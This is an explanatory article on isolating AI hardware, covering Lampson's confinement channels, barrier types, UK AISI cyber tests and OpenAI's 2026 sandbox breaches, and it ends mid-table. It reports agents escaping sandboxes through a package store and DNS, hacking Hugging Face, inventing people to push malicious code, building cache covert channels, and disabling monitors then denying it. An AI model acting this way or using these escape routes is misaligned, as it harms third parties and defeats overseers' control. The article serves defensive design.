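# Isolating AI hardware from remote access, including access by other AI systems

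## What hardware isolation of an AI system is, and whom it keeps out

Hardware isolation of an AI system means running the system on computers that can exchange data with other systems only through channels their owner has approved. The barrier may be the lack of a cable, a device that passes data one way, or a processor feature that locks part of the memory. Armies, stock exchanges and nuclear plants isolated their computers long before AI companies did. AI companies need to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learned in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A newer concern is that many models now work as agents, which run programs, open files and use networks with little supervision, and an agent may access systems its operator did not want it to access. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on agents that escaped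 during training from several sandboxes (restricted environments in which a program runs without free access to the rest of the machine or network). The barrier may therefore have to stop an AI from getting in or out.

### The machine and its entrances

A question typed into an AI service travels over a network to a server in a data centre. An ordinary processor (CPU) receives it and passes it to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the model's arithmetic and hold its weights in their memory. The answer goes back over the network. According to Nvidia, its DGX B300, a current example of such a server, has eight GPUs with 2.3 terabytes of memory between them, two CPUs with two terabytes of their own, ten drives, and fourteen network ports in total.

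| Part | Purpose | How a remote party could come in |
|---|---|---|
| Eight cluster ports | Join the GPUs to those of other servers | From any other server in the cluster |
| Four storage and management ports | Fetch files and carry administrators' commands | Through a doctored file or an administrator's computer |
| One host port | Gives staff access to the operating system | With a stolen password |
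| One management-controller port | Lets staff run the machine from afar | Through the controller, even while the server is off |
| CPU and its memory | Run the operating system | From another program on the same machine |
| GPUs and their memory | Run the model | From another customer's job on the same chip |
| Drives | Keep software and data | Through an update that someone altered before it arrived |

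Every prompt is an entrance too, since it is outside data on which the model acts.

People often forget the management controller, but a server is not isolated while the controller's cable is plugged in, even if its other network cables are unplugged. The controller is a small second computer on the server's board that works apart from the operating system, even when the server is shut down, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) explains. On the DGX B300 it offers a remote keyboard, screen and mouse. The NSA warns that attackers can use the controller's firmware, the built-in software that runs it, to control a server while bypassing the usual security tools. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in one widely used controller firmware, and in June 2025 CISA (2025) listed a flaw in firmware from the same vendor,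 American Megatrends, as one that attackers were already exploiting. Nvidia advises keeping these controllers on an isolated network of their own.

### Keeping outsiders out and keeping the model in

An operator may isolate an AI system to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights, reading users' data or taking control of the model, or to stop the model itself from sending data out or using computers without permission. A mechanism can achieve the first aim and do nothing for the second.

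A trusted execution environment is a region of a processor that protects code and data from the machine's other software and from its operator. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives the examples of phones, which use one to guard fingerprints and cryptographic keys, and cloud companies, which sell the same protection as "confidential computing". A company can run its own model inside one without exposing the weights to the machine's host (*KNOX*, 2026), which serves the first aim well.

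Suppose a patient sends her medical records to an analysis program running in such an environment on a stranger's machine. The hardware encrypts the memory, so the machine's owner cannot read the records there. But the patient did not write the program, and its author may be working with the machine's owner. The program has to request ordinary services from the operating system, such as reading a file, and it can leak her records a few bits at a time through the size and number of those requests, without breaking the encryption. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) adds a sandbox inside the protected region to stop the program from leaking the records, while the hardware still keeps the machine's owner out.

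An AI agent can take the place of the analysis program. If an operator puts the agent and the software that supervises it into one protected region, the region shields both from the host but doesn't shield the supervisor from the agent. *Airlock* therefore gives each its own region and sends all of the agent's network and file traffic through the supervisor's. Abdollahi and colleagues found that this separation reduced data throughput between the two regions by 51 to 70 percent in the prototype, but they expect it to have little effect on typical agent tasks.

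### The confinement problem

Containing an untrusted program is an old problem in computer science, and Butler Lampson of Xerox named it the confinement problem. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs a program, the "service", that somebody else wrote. Designers already knew how to stop the service from reading files that the customer had not given it. The confinement problem is to stop it from passing on the data that she did give it. Lampson observed that a service that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong answers, while a leak generally leaves none. His description needs very little change if the service is an AI model and the customer is its operator.

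He sorted the ways out into three classes:

- Storage channels are places that the confined program can write to and an outside program can read, at once or later. A file left in a shared folder is one.
- Legitimate channels have an approved purpose and carry something extra. Lampson's example is the bill, which the service's owner has to receive and in which a few bits, or tens of bits, can hide.
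- Covert channels use something that nobody meant for communication, such as the load on the machine. The service works hard or idles, and a program running alongside notices the difference. The signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets a message through reliably however small the effect is, provided it is not zero.

Lampson found total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, "quite impractical" because even a routine request to the operating system counts as a call. His second rule lets the confined program call others if they are also confined or if the customer trusts them. The operating system's core then has to be trustworthy, which means finding and blocking every channel through it. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

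For the legitimate and covert channels he proposed "masking", in which the customer, not the service, decides what goes into them. She works out the bill in advance, and the operating system slows the program down or adds dummy work until the load reveals nothing. If the overhead is too high, she can limit the rate of the leak instead of stopping it.

Masking suits an AI model poorly, because an operator who could fix the model's answers in advance, as a customer can fix a bill, would not need the model. Answers that leave the isolated machine therefore remain a legitimate channel that may carry extra information. The cap is the more promising of Lampson's two remedies for that channel.

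### Three forms of access between AI systems

The most familiar form of access by another AI system is a break-in from outside. The AI can use the same routes as a human intruder, and its target may be the weights, the users' data or the machine itself.

An AI inside the isolated system may also contact an AI outside it, for example by asking a public chatbot a question or leaving data where another agent will find it. Barriers against intruders can fail to stop this because many firewalls (filters on network traffic) block incoming connections by default and allow outgoing ones.

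Two AIs on shared hardware may exchange data without permission, even if no network connects them. GPUs are expensive, so cloud companies divide one among several customers. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) tested Nvidia's GH200, a module that combines a CPU and a GPU, using the partitions that Nvidia provides to keep customers apart. Two programs in separate partitions exchanged about 8,500 bits a second, with 1.5 percent of the bits wrong. The researchers wrote both programs to do this, so the experiment shows that the channel exists, but not whether an AI would find it unaided.

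A channel that carries 8,500 bits a second can send roughly a thousand characters of text each second. Leaking a terabyte of weights at that speed would take about thirty years, so the channel is nearly useless for stealing a large model, but it is more than fast enough for two models to exchange text.

The same hardware also has a side channel, an unintended leak that needs no cooperation from the party whose information leaks. From one partition, Nazaraliyev and colleagues estimated the length of the prompts that a language model was processing in another, with an average error of 4.6 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nvidia told them that it does not consider the findings a security issue because the leak is coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. The researchers reply that their attack does not need a shared NVLink connection.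 They seem to have the stronger argument on this point, although a coarse leak does matter less to a customer who only wants to keep the text of the prompts secret.

### Barriers ranked by what they share

Each of these channels ran through something both sides shared. That suggests a rough way to rank barriers, by what the two sides still have in common.

The weakest barriers leave both sides on one kernel, the core of the operating system. *SideKernel* (2026) puts containers, which give each program its own view of files and network, in this group. Many sandboxes for AI agents work this way. They can provide useful protections, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends a restricted view of the files, bounded network access and no passwords or keys without an explicit grant. But a single flaw in the shared kernel may undo all these protections. The GH200 experiment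 also belongs in this group, because the two customers' containers shared a GPU driver, which runs as part of the kernel.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer. A program called the hypervisor creates several on one physical machine and keeps them apart. They share a processor, but each has its own kernel. A firm that rents a small server from a cloud company usually gets a virtual machine. Information can still leak between virtual machines through covert and side channels in the shared chips, and giving each customer a separate GPU does not always prevent this. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) rented virtual machines on Google's cloud with separate GPUs of an older generation. An NVLink connection that neither machine was using still joined the GPUs. Through it, the researchers could use one machine to identify which cartoon character the other was drawing, with an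 accuracy score above 88 percent.

Separate machines may still share a network. In that case, an operator can install a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. For example, a dam can use one to publish its water flow to people downstream while blocking commands from the internet to the floodgates. A diode that only lets data out doesn't prevent leaks. Reversing it does, but a poisoned file can then get in.

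An air-gapped computer or network has no wired or wireless link to the outside, and may share only a building and its staff with outside systems. Stock exchanges keep some internal systems this way. Staff carry files across the gap on drives, which can also carry malware, as when Stuxnet reached an Iranian nuclear plant on a thumb drive. Researchers have also sent data from air-gapped computers to nearby devices by sound, heat and radio, which is one reason it matters what other devices are in the room.

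The last group of systems shares nothing, not even a building, staff or drives. This is Lampson's total isolation applied to a whole machine, and it has the same defect, because running the model is pointless unless somebody brings it questions and takes away its answers.

The ranking is based on the number of shared parts, which gives little indication of how well those parts are managed. An air-gapped machine could easily leak more than a well-kept virtual machine if people carelessly connect and remove drives throughout the day.

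### Four questions for any isolation claim

Four questions help more than a rank alone in deciding whether to believe that a system is isolated. *Airlock* can serve as a first example to try them on.

1. Whom does the barrier keep out, or in? *Airlock* is meant to hold against a hostile host and against an agent that has taken over its own virtual machine. It makes no promise about an attacker who can touch the hardware.

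2. Which channels remain? Whatever the user's policy allows stays open, and an agent may misuse a service it has permission to use. Timing and contention for shared resources remain as well.

3. What must the operator trust? The usual term is the trusted computing base: everything that has to work correctly for the security claim to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, an entry in the US standards institute's glossary, covers hardware, firmware and software, to which one should add people. In *Airlock* the list runs from the processor and its firmware to the supervisor's whole virtual machine and the user who writes the policy. Even a flawless base may leak, since a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains.

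4. What evidence supports the claim? It may be a test, an outside audit, a mathematical proof or an attestation, which is a signed report from the hardware stating what hardware and software is running. The patient in the earlier example would ask for an attestation before sending her records, to check that the sandbox is the one she expects. Evidence for one claim does not carry over to others: *AI Sandboxes* (2026) accepts that mechanisms such as containers can establish isolation, but asks for additional evidence for any other assurance about an AI system. Attestation has a narrower reach than its name suggests. By the account of Abdollahi and colleagues, it cannot prove that an agent is honest, or that software which was sound when the hardware measured it has stayed that way.

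## AI systems as remote attackers: the UK AI Security Institute's tests

How strong a barrier must be depends on who is attacking it. Since 2023, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well AI systems attack computers. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

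These tasks are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each one tests a narrow skill. A real break-in takes dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with vulnerable computers.

### The simulated network

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. It has about 20 computers on four subnets (separate sections of the network), according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model works alone and starts with access to the network.

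AISI counts how many of the 32 steps the model completes and plots the count against the tokens used. A run ends at 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI repeats the attack, usually ten times, and calculates each model's average number of steps and counts its complete takeovers. The average is useful because most models never complete the attack.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April and was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Anthropic expected other companies to take another six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. About three weeks later, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 2 of 10 runs (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). Later in May, AISI reported 3 finished runs out of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 out of 10 for a newer checkpoint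 (saved version) of Mythos Preview.

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and six in ten with about 26 to 88 percent. The second test range, "Cooling Tower", gives better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview never finished it and got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the industrial ones. The newer checkpoint was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

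An intruder needs to succeed only once. At a success rate of 3 in 10, ten attempts give a 97 percent chance of at least one takeover if the attempts are independent. This also assumes that nobody notices the failures, which is true on the range but less likely on a monitored network.

The Decoder reports that AISI found that every model it tested cheated in its cyber evaluations, for instance by searching the internet for solutions. The scores may therefore partly measure how well models find published answers. This should not reassure defenders much, since a real intruder can also search the internet.

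### How fast attackers improve, and who has them

AISI tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated the horizon's doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. At those rates, the horizon would grow nearly threefold or nearly sixfold in a year.

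Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI cannot tell by how much, because its tasks are too short. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Its limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt lowers the scores, and without it the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

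The companies that make the strongest models can watch how customers use them and cut off attackers. They can't do this once they publish a model's weights, because anyone can then run a private copy and remove its safeguards. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on "The Last Ones".

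If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of projection, since open-weight developers may not reproduce such a large jump. In a joint assessment with its US counterpart, AISI found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, still trailed the leading closed models from the US. A weaker model may still be good enough to attack a poorly defended target, though. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can autonomously break into weakly defended company networks.

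The safeguards on closed models can fail too. AISI's testers took six hours to develop a prompt that overcame GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. Operators of isolated hardware therefore have little reason to assume that only governments and AI companies can attack it with a capable AI.

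### The July 2026 runs with internet access

In July 2026 AISI ran seven models through a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in total to compare a new range with an existing one. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. AISI gave them live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that the models' developers use to block misuse. OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models tested, states that the prompt named the networks to attack and several systems to leave alone, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

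AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

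AISI had granted the access, so this was not an escape. None of the agents tried to break out of the virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, so the runs provide no evidence of how strong those virtual machines were. AISI wanted the agents to stay inside the simulated networks, but nothing on the network enforced that limit, and the open outgoing connection let the agents reach anyone on the internet.

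The agents also used the internet to help each other. One left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. In Lampson's terms, the website was a storage channel, and putting agents in separate virtual machines does not close such a channel if they can all reach the same website.

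AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, up to three days after the first unsanctioned action, and contained the incident within about an hour. The alert came from general monitoring because AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation in real time. It is now building one, as well as finer controls on network access. It has also decided that testers must justify internet access each time instead of getting it by default.

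AISI found several causes, including an error in the prompt that led the agent in some runs to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. This matters a great deal for understanding what the models were trying to do, but less for designing a barrier, because the messages reached real people either way.

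In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, like Mythos 5, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software that others install, and did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI ran those tests entirely in simulation.

Other testers connected agents to the internet by mistake. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, told agents they had no internet access, but a set-up error gave them access. One agent broke into a real website whose address happened to match the name of the fictional target. Anthropic found four incidents with the same cause in tests that an outside partner had built. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, reviewed a wider set of cases and concluded that in most of them the agent used access that someone had granted or left open. OpenAI treats its agents' attack on Hugging Face in the same month as a separate matter. For the ordinary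 cases, an operator would learn more by checking that the test machine cannot reach the internet than by strengthening the sandbox.

### What the results imply for isolated hardware

"The Last Ones" is easier to attack than a well-run company network because it has no active defenders or defensive software, and models face no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

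Tests that include defences suggest that the defences help. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models on simulated networks with defensive software on the machines. It found that models could sometimes get past the software, but they struggled with long chains of steps and left warning signs, and the same model's results varied widely from run to run. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also observed in March 2026 that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, though it wrote this before Mythos Preview appeared.

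The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. It scored 52 percent for evasion, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI, however, reports that Astra found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to take full control, and OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the "critical" level on the company's own scale for cyber risk. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Even if Irregular's more reassuring result is right, it would be rash to rely on the limits of a 2026 model when designing hardware that will be used for years.

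Virtual machines call for similar caution. In March 2026, researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford tested whether agents could escape from containers. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that leading models escaped badly configured containers but failed on tasks that required attacking the kernel itself. The researchers ran the containers inside virtual machines so that any agent that escaped would still be confined. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a tester's finding from August 2026 that a capable model could escape an ordinary virtual machine. An operator can still use a virtual machine as one layer, but it should not be the last layer between a capable agent and anything valuable.

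These results do not apply directly to air-gapped machines. In "The Last Ones", the model is already on the network and reaches every target through it. The test includes no computer disconnected from that network, so even success in all ten runs would not be direct evidence that a model could cross an air gap.

A model that completes the attack on the range has taken over all four subnets, so an operator cannot rely on a subnet boundary to protect a GPU server if the machines around it are vulnerable. Even if the server is otherwise disconnected from the network, one forgotten cable, such as the management controller's, would put it within an intruder's reach.

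The July runs may be more relevant to an air-gapped machine than the range is, because the agent targeted software that other people install. Staff at an isolated site have to bring in updates from outside. If the maintainer had approved the malicious code and an operator had carried the project's next release in on a drive, the code could have crossed the air gap as Stuxnet did. Once inside, it might have damaged the machine or tampered with the model's answers. To steal the weights, it would also have needed a way to send them out.

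## OpenAI's training environment: the 2026 breaches and the move offline

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Unlike the agents in AISI's tests that month, they had not been given internet access. They got out through an internal service that OpenAI had connected to their sandboxes so that they could install software. By October, OpenAI had moved the training of its most advanced models onto a stored copy of the web.

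### A package store that became a message board

OpenAI trains its agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Each attempt runs in a sandbox, in this case a virtual computer in the cloud, and OpenAI intended most agents to work alone. Some tasks require extra software packages, so OpenAI let sandboxes without internet access contact Artifactory, a commercial package store that it ran on its own network. Artifactory had internet access so that it could download packages.

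According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note in Artifactory on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May an agent used a flaw in Artifactory to send a request to the open internet. Agents described such discoveries in their notes, so others could reuse them. By late June some agents had administrator rights over Artifactory. On 4 July the agents overloaded it and it crashed.

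One OpenAI team had noticed an agent posting messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled the crash did not know about the message board. Their staff closed a known hole, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the messages. On 8 July, the day OpenAI records the rebuild as complete, agents reached the internet again by another route and set up a new board.

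The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, calls this response a band-aid and notes that OpenAI rebuilt the machine without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Patching the flaw might have slowed the agents down, but it would not have changed the setup they were exploiting, in which every sandbox could write to Artifactory and Artifactory could reach the internet.

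### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. It ran them without some of the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure what the models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

When agents were stuck, they looked for answers on other companies' systems. On 9 July one took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. On 10 July another found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet, and from 11 July agents used them to get into Hugging Face's own servers. They ran code on dozens of servers, gained full control of one, copied a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the staff's messaging system. Green adds that the agents searched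 the staff's messages for mentions of their own evaluation.

None of this raised the agents' scores. Most of them had already worked out the flag from code published online. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the grader checks how an agent found the flag, but OpenAI was using a version without that check.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack.

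A barrier has to be much stronger to contain 1,200 agents than to contain one. If each agent independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70 percent. Perhaps one or two will get out if the agents cannot communicate, but if they share a message board, an agent that finds a way out can tell the rest how to follow.

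The messages also changed what some agents were willing to do. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents read the board and refused to take part. Keeping agents apart also protects each one from instructions that no human gave.

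Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The agents had by then turned back to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster that supported the virtual machines. This access may be the most worrying detail for anyone designing a barrier, because whoever controls the computers that run the sandboxes may be able to alter the sandboxes. A security alert that day led OpenAI to discover the activity, 54 days after the first unintended connection to the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

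OpenAI had software that reads its models' reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but was not running it on these evaluations. When OpenAI later replayed the incident with its expanded monitoring, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is weak evidence that the monitors would catch future incidents, because OpenAI had used its investigation of this one to make them better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

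### What one permitted connection allows

A sandbox with one permitted connection could reach everything that the service at the other end can reach. Artifactory had an internet link, so exploiting a few software flaws could give any sandbox internet access. OpenAI had tested the sandbox but did not know about the flaws in Artifactory.

The message board had a different cause. Artifactory let many sandboxes store files that other sandboxes could read, which makes it a storage channel in Lampson's sense. It would have been one even without an internet connection.

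OpenAI could have removed the way out by filling the package store in advance and then disconnecting it. It could have kept agents from using the store as a message board by giving each sandbox its own copy and deleting that copy when the task ended. Staff would have to predict which packages the agents will need, and OpenAI would have to pay to store the copies, but an agent that found a flaw in such a store would gain far less from it.

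In Anthropic's four incidents, which were simpler, a set-up error had left the internet connection open. Anthropic disclosed the first three on 30 July (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, and in one case Mythos 5 published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems.

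Checking the test machine's internet connection would probably have caught Anthropic's error but not OpenAI's, because direct connections from OpenAI's sandboxes to the internet failed, as intended. To find OpenAI's problem, a tester would have had to list every service the sandboxes could contact and everything those services could contact.

### The August changes and the September failure

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

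OpenAI used the time to rebuild the barriers. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and required stronger sandboxes for any program that runs code written by a model. The requirement covered software that a model could compromise just by giving it input, which is roughly what had happened to Artifactory. OpenAI also redesigned the network so that compromising one program or service would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

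OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of that work. Staff are supposed to pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

On 20 September an agent still managed to reach the internet from its sandbox. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. Its search tool didn't help, and the sandbox blocked its attempts to reach search engines directly. But OpenAI had misconfigured DNS, the service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name, so the sandbox's DNS service was passing queries to the outside. The agent used this service to send questions to a public chatbot.

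The chatbot answers anyone, so the agent did not need to break into its servers. DNS is also easy to overlook as a route out because it seems only to look up names. As with Artifactory, the agent could not reach the internet directly but could reach a service that was connected to it.

Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that OpenAI's staff received an alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first answer, and that a reviewer picked it up three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, although OpenAI's own rule allowed 30 minutes. Business Today says the early alert let staff investigate while the run was still going. The monitoring worked well, but an agent can do a great deal in the time it took to stop the run.

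OpenAI blocked the route in two independent places, restricted DNS to approved names, and decided not to resume training that model. It also paused training of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October.

### The offline world

On 23 October OpenAI described the new arrangement in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its frontier models now train without access to the live internet. They use an "offline world", OpenAI's term for a large collection of web pages it has copied, indexed and stored. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that an agent can still search, open a browser, operate a computer and run code, but can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised it to contact.

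Stored pages are enough for practising search and reading, but they are less useful for learning to place an order or post on a forum, because there is no working website behind them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) mentions simulated online environments alongside the stored copies. Researchers have already built such environments. WebArena, for example, runs its own shopping site, forum and software-development platform with realistic data, and checks whether an agent completed its task. Agents can act freely on these sites without affecting anyone.

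凤凰网's *OpenAI造了个"假互联网"，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) describes a barrier with several layers around the agents. An agent runs in a container inside a lightweight virtual machine on a physical server. Around the server, firewalls limit network connections, and access rules decide which cloud services each program may use. OpenAI designed this outer layer to hold even if an agent takes over the server. Monitoring covers all the layers so that staff can pause a run.

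Anthropic had made a similar change about two weeks earlier. Clubic reports that Anthropic cut internet access for all its internal evaluations, while InfoCom describes a restriction on its newer models. OpenAI's policy covers training and most evaluations, so some evaluations may still use the live internet. These exempt evaluations deserve at least as much attention as the policy itself, because the July incidents at AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all happened during evaluations.

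### What OpenAI's red team found

OpenAI tested the new barriers by having teams of its own agents attack them. Their goals were to reach the live internet, cross a security boundary inside OpenAI's network, or communicate with agents in other sandboxes. They worked on isolated copies of the research infrastructure and used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*. OpenAI gave them its source code, configuration details and documents describing possible weaknesses. An agent in training would not normally have all this, so the test was harder on the barriers than ordinary training would be.

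The agents found flaws in several virtual-machine projects that let them escape to the host. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI sent fixes to the developers of widely used software, including the Linux kernel, gVisor and Kata Containers. The fixes also benefit other companies that use this software, but Diario TI notes that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

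In some tests, OpenAI assumed that the inner layers had already failed. It gave an agent complete control of its host machine, with no monitors to stop it, and tested whether the outer layer would still keep the agent off the internet. In one of these tests, the agent went through a metrics service that the firewall allowed it to contact and got another service behind it to contact an outside address.

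After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reduced the number of services with outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. The red team found flaws in almost all of these that gave it limited forms of internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since patched the services and tightened the network rules around them.

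The agents also communicated between virtual machines that had no network connection or shared files. They used the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that the virtual machines on a server share. One agent changed what was in the cache, and the other detected the change from how quickly its own data loaded. Human researchers had already done this in 2017 between two virtual machines on Amazon's cloud, fast enough to carry a remote login session. OpenAI's agents found three more channels, through shared storage, competition for processor time and a cache of security certificates in the offline world. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September OpenAI had advised developers to attack every service that a model can touch in training, including the stored web. The agents' use of the certificate cache supports that advice.

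These channels are less alarming than they first appear, because OpenAI had asked the agents to communicate and, in most of the tests, pointed them to the channel or supplied a protocol. Most of the channels are also slow and hard for a model to use. But in the 2026 breaches, agents had already looked for ways to communicate without being asked, and in the tests, some built a channel through shared hardware once they had a hint, though nobody has shown an agent both seeking out and building such a channel unprompted.

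OpenAI responded to the hardware channels mainly by adding monitoring checks for agents trying to collaborate. The checks may catch these agents, but the channels remain as long as the agents share a processor. A more thorough remedy is to stop sharing the processor, for example by giving models their own cores, as the proposed hypervisor Guillotine would.

OpenAI summarised the results in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), saying that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This allows for routes that are hard to exploit, and for easy ones that would alert the monitors, so containment depends heavily on the monitors and on somebody acting on their alerts.

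The monitors are also vulnerable if the agents they watch can edit them. Clubic reports that in early October two OpenAI agents weakened the monitors while doing ordinary programming work inside the company. One switched off alerts to the security team, and the other removed its own monitoring module and then denied doing so. OpenAI found that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

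OpenAI now attacks the system continuously and includes the results in its safety cases, the written arguments it uses to decide whether training can go ahead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, concludes from the Hugging Face incident that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

### Offline but not air-gapped

OpenAI's training environment is not air-gapped. In October it still had outside links for metrics, logging and authentication, and researchers still run their experiments remotely. "Offline" means that OpenAI does not let the models use the live internet. In November OpenAI described network perimeters that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet", which overstates the isolation if the outside links remain.

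An air gap around the data centre would have stopped some of the events of 2026 and not others:

| Event | Form of access | Would an air gap have stopped it? |
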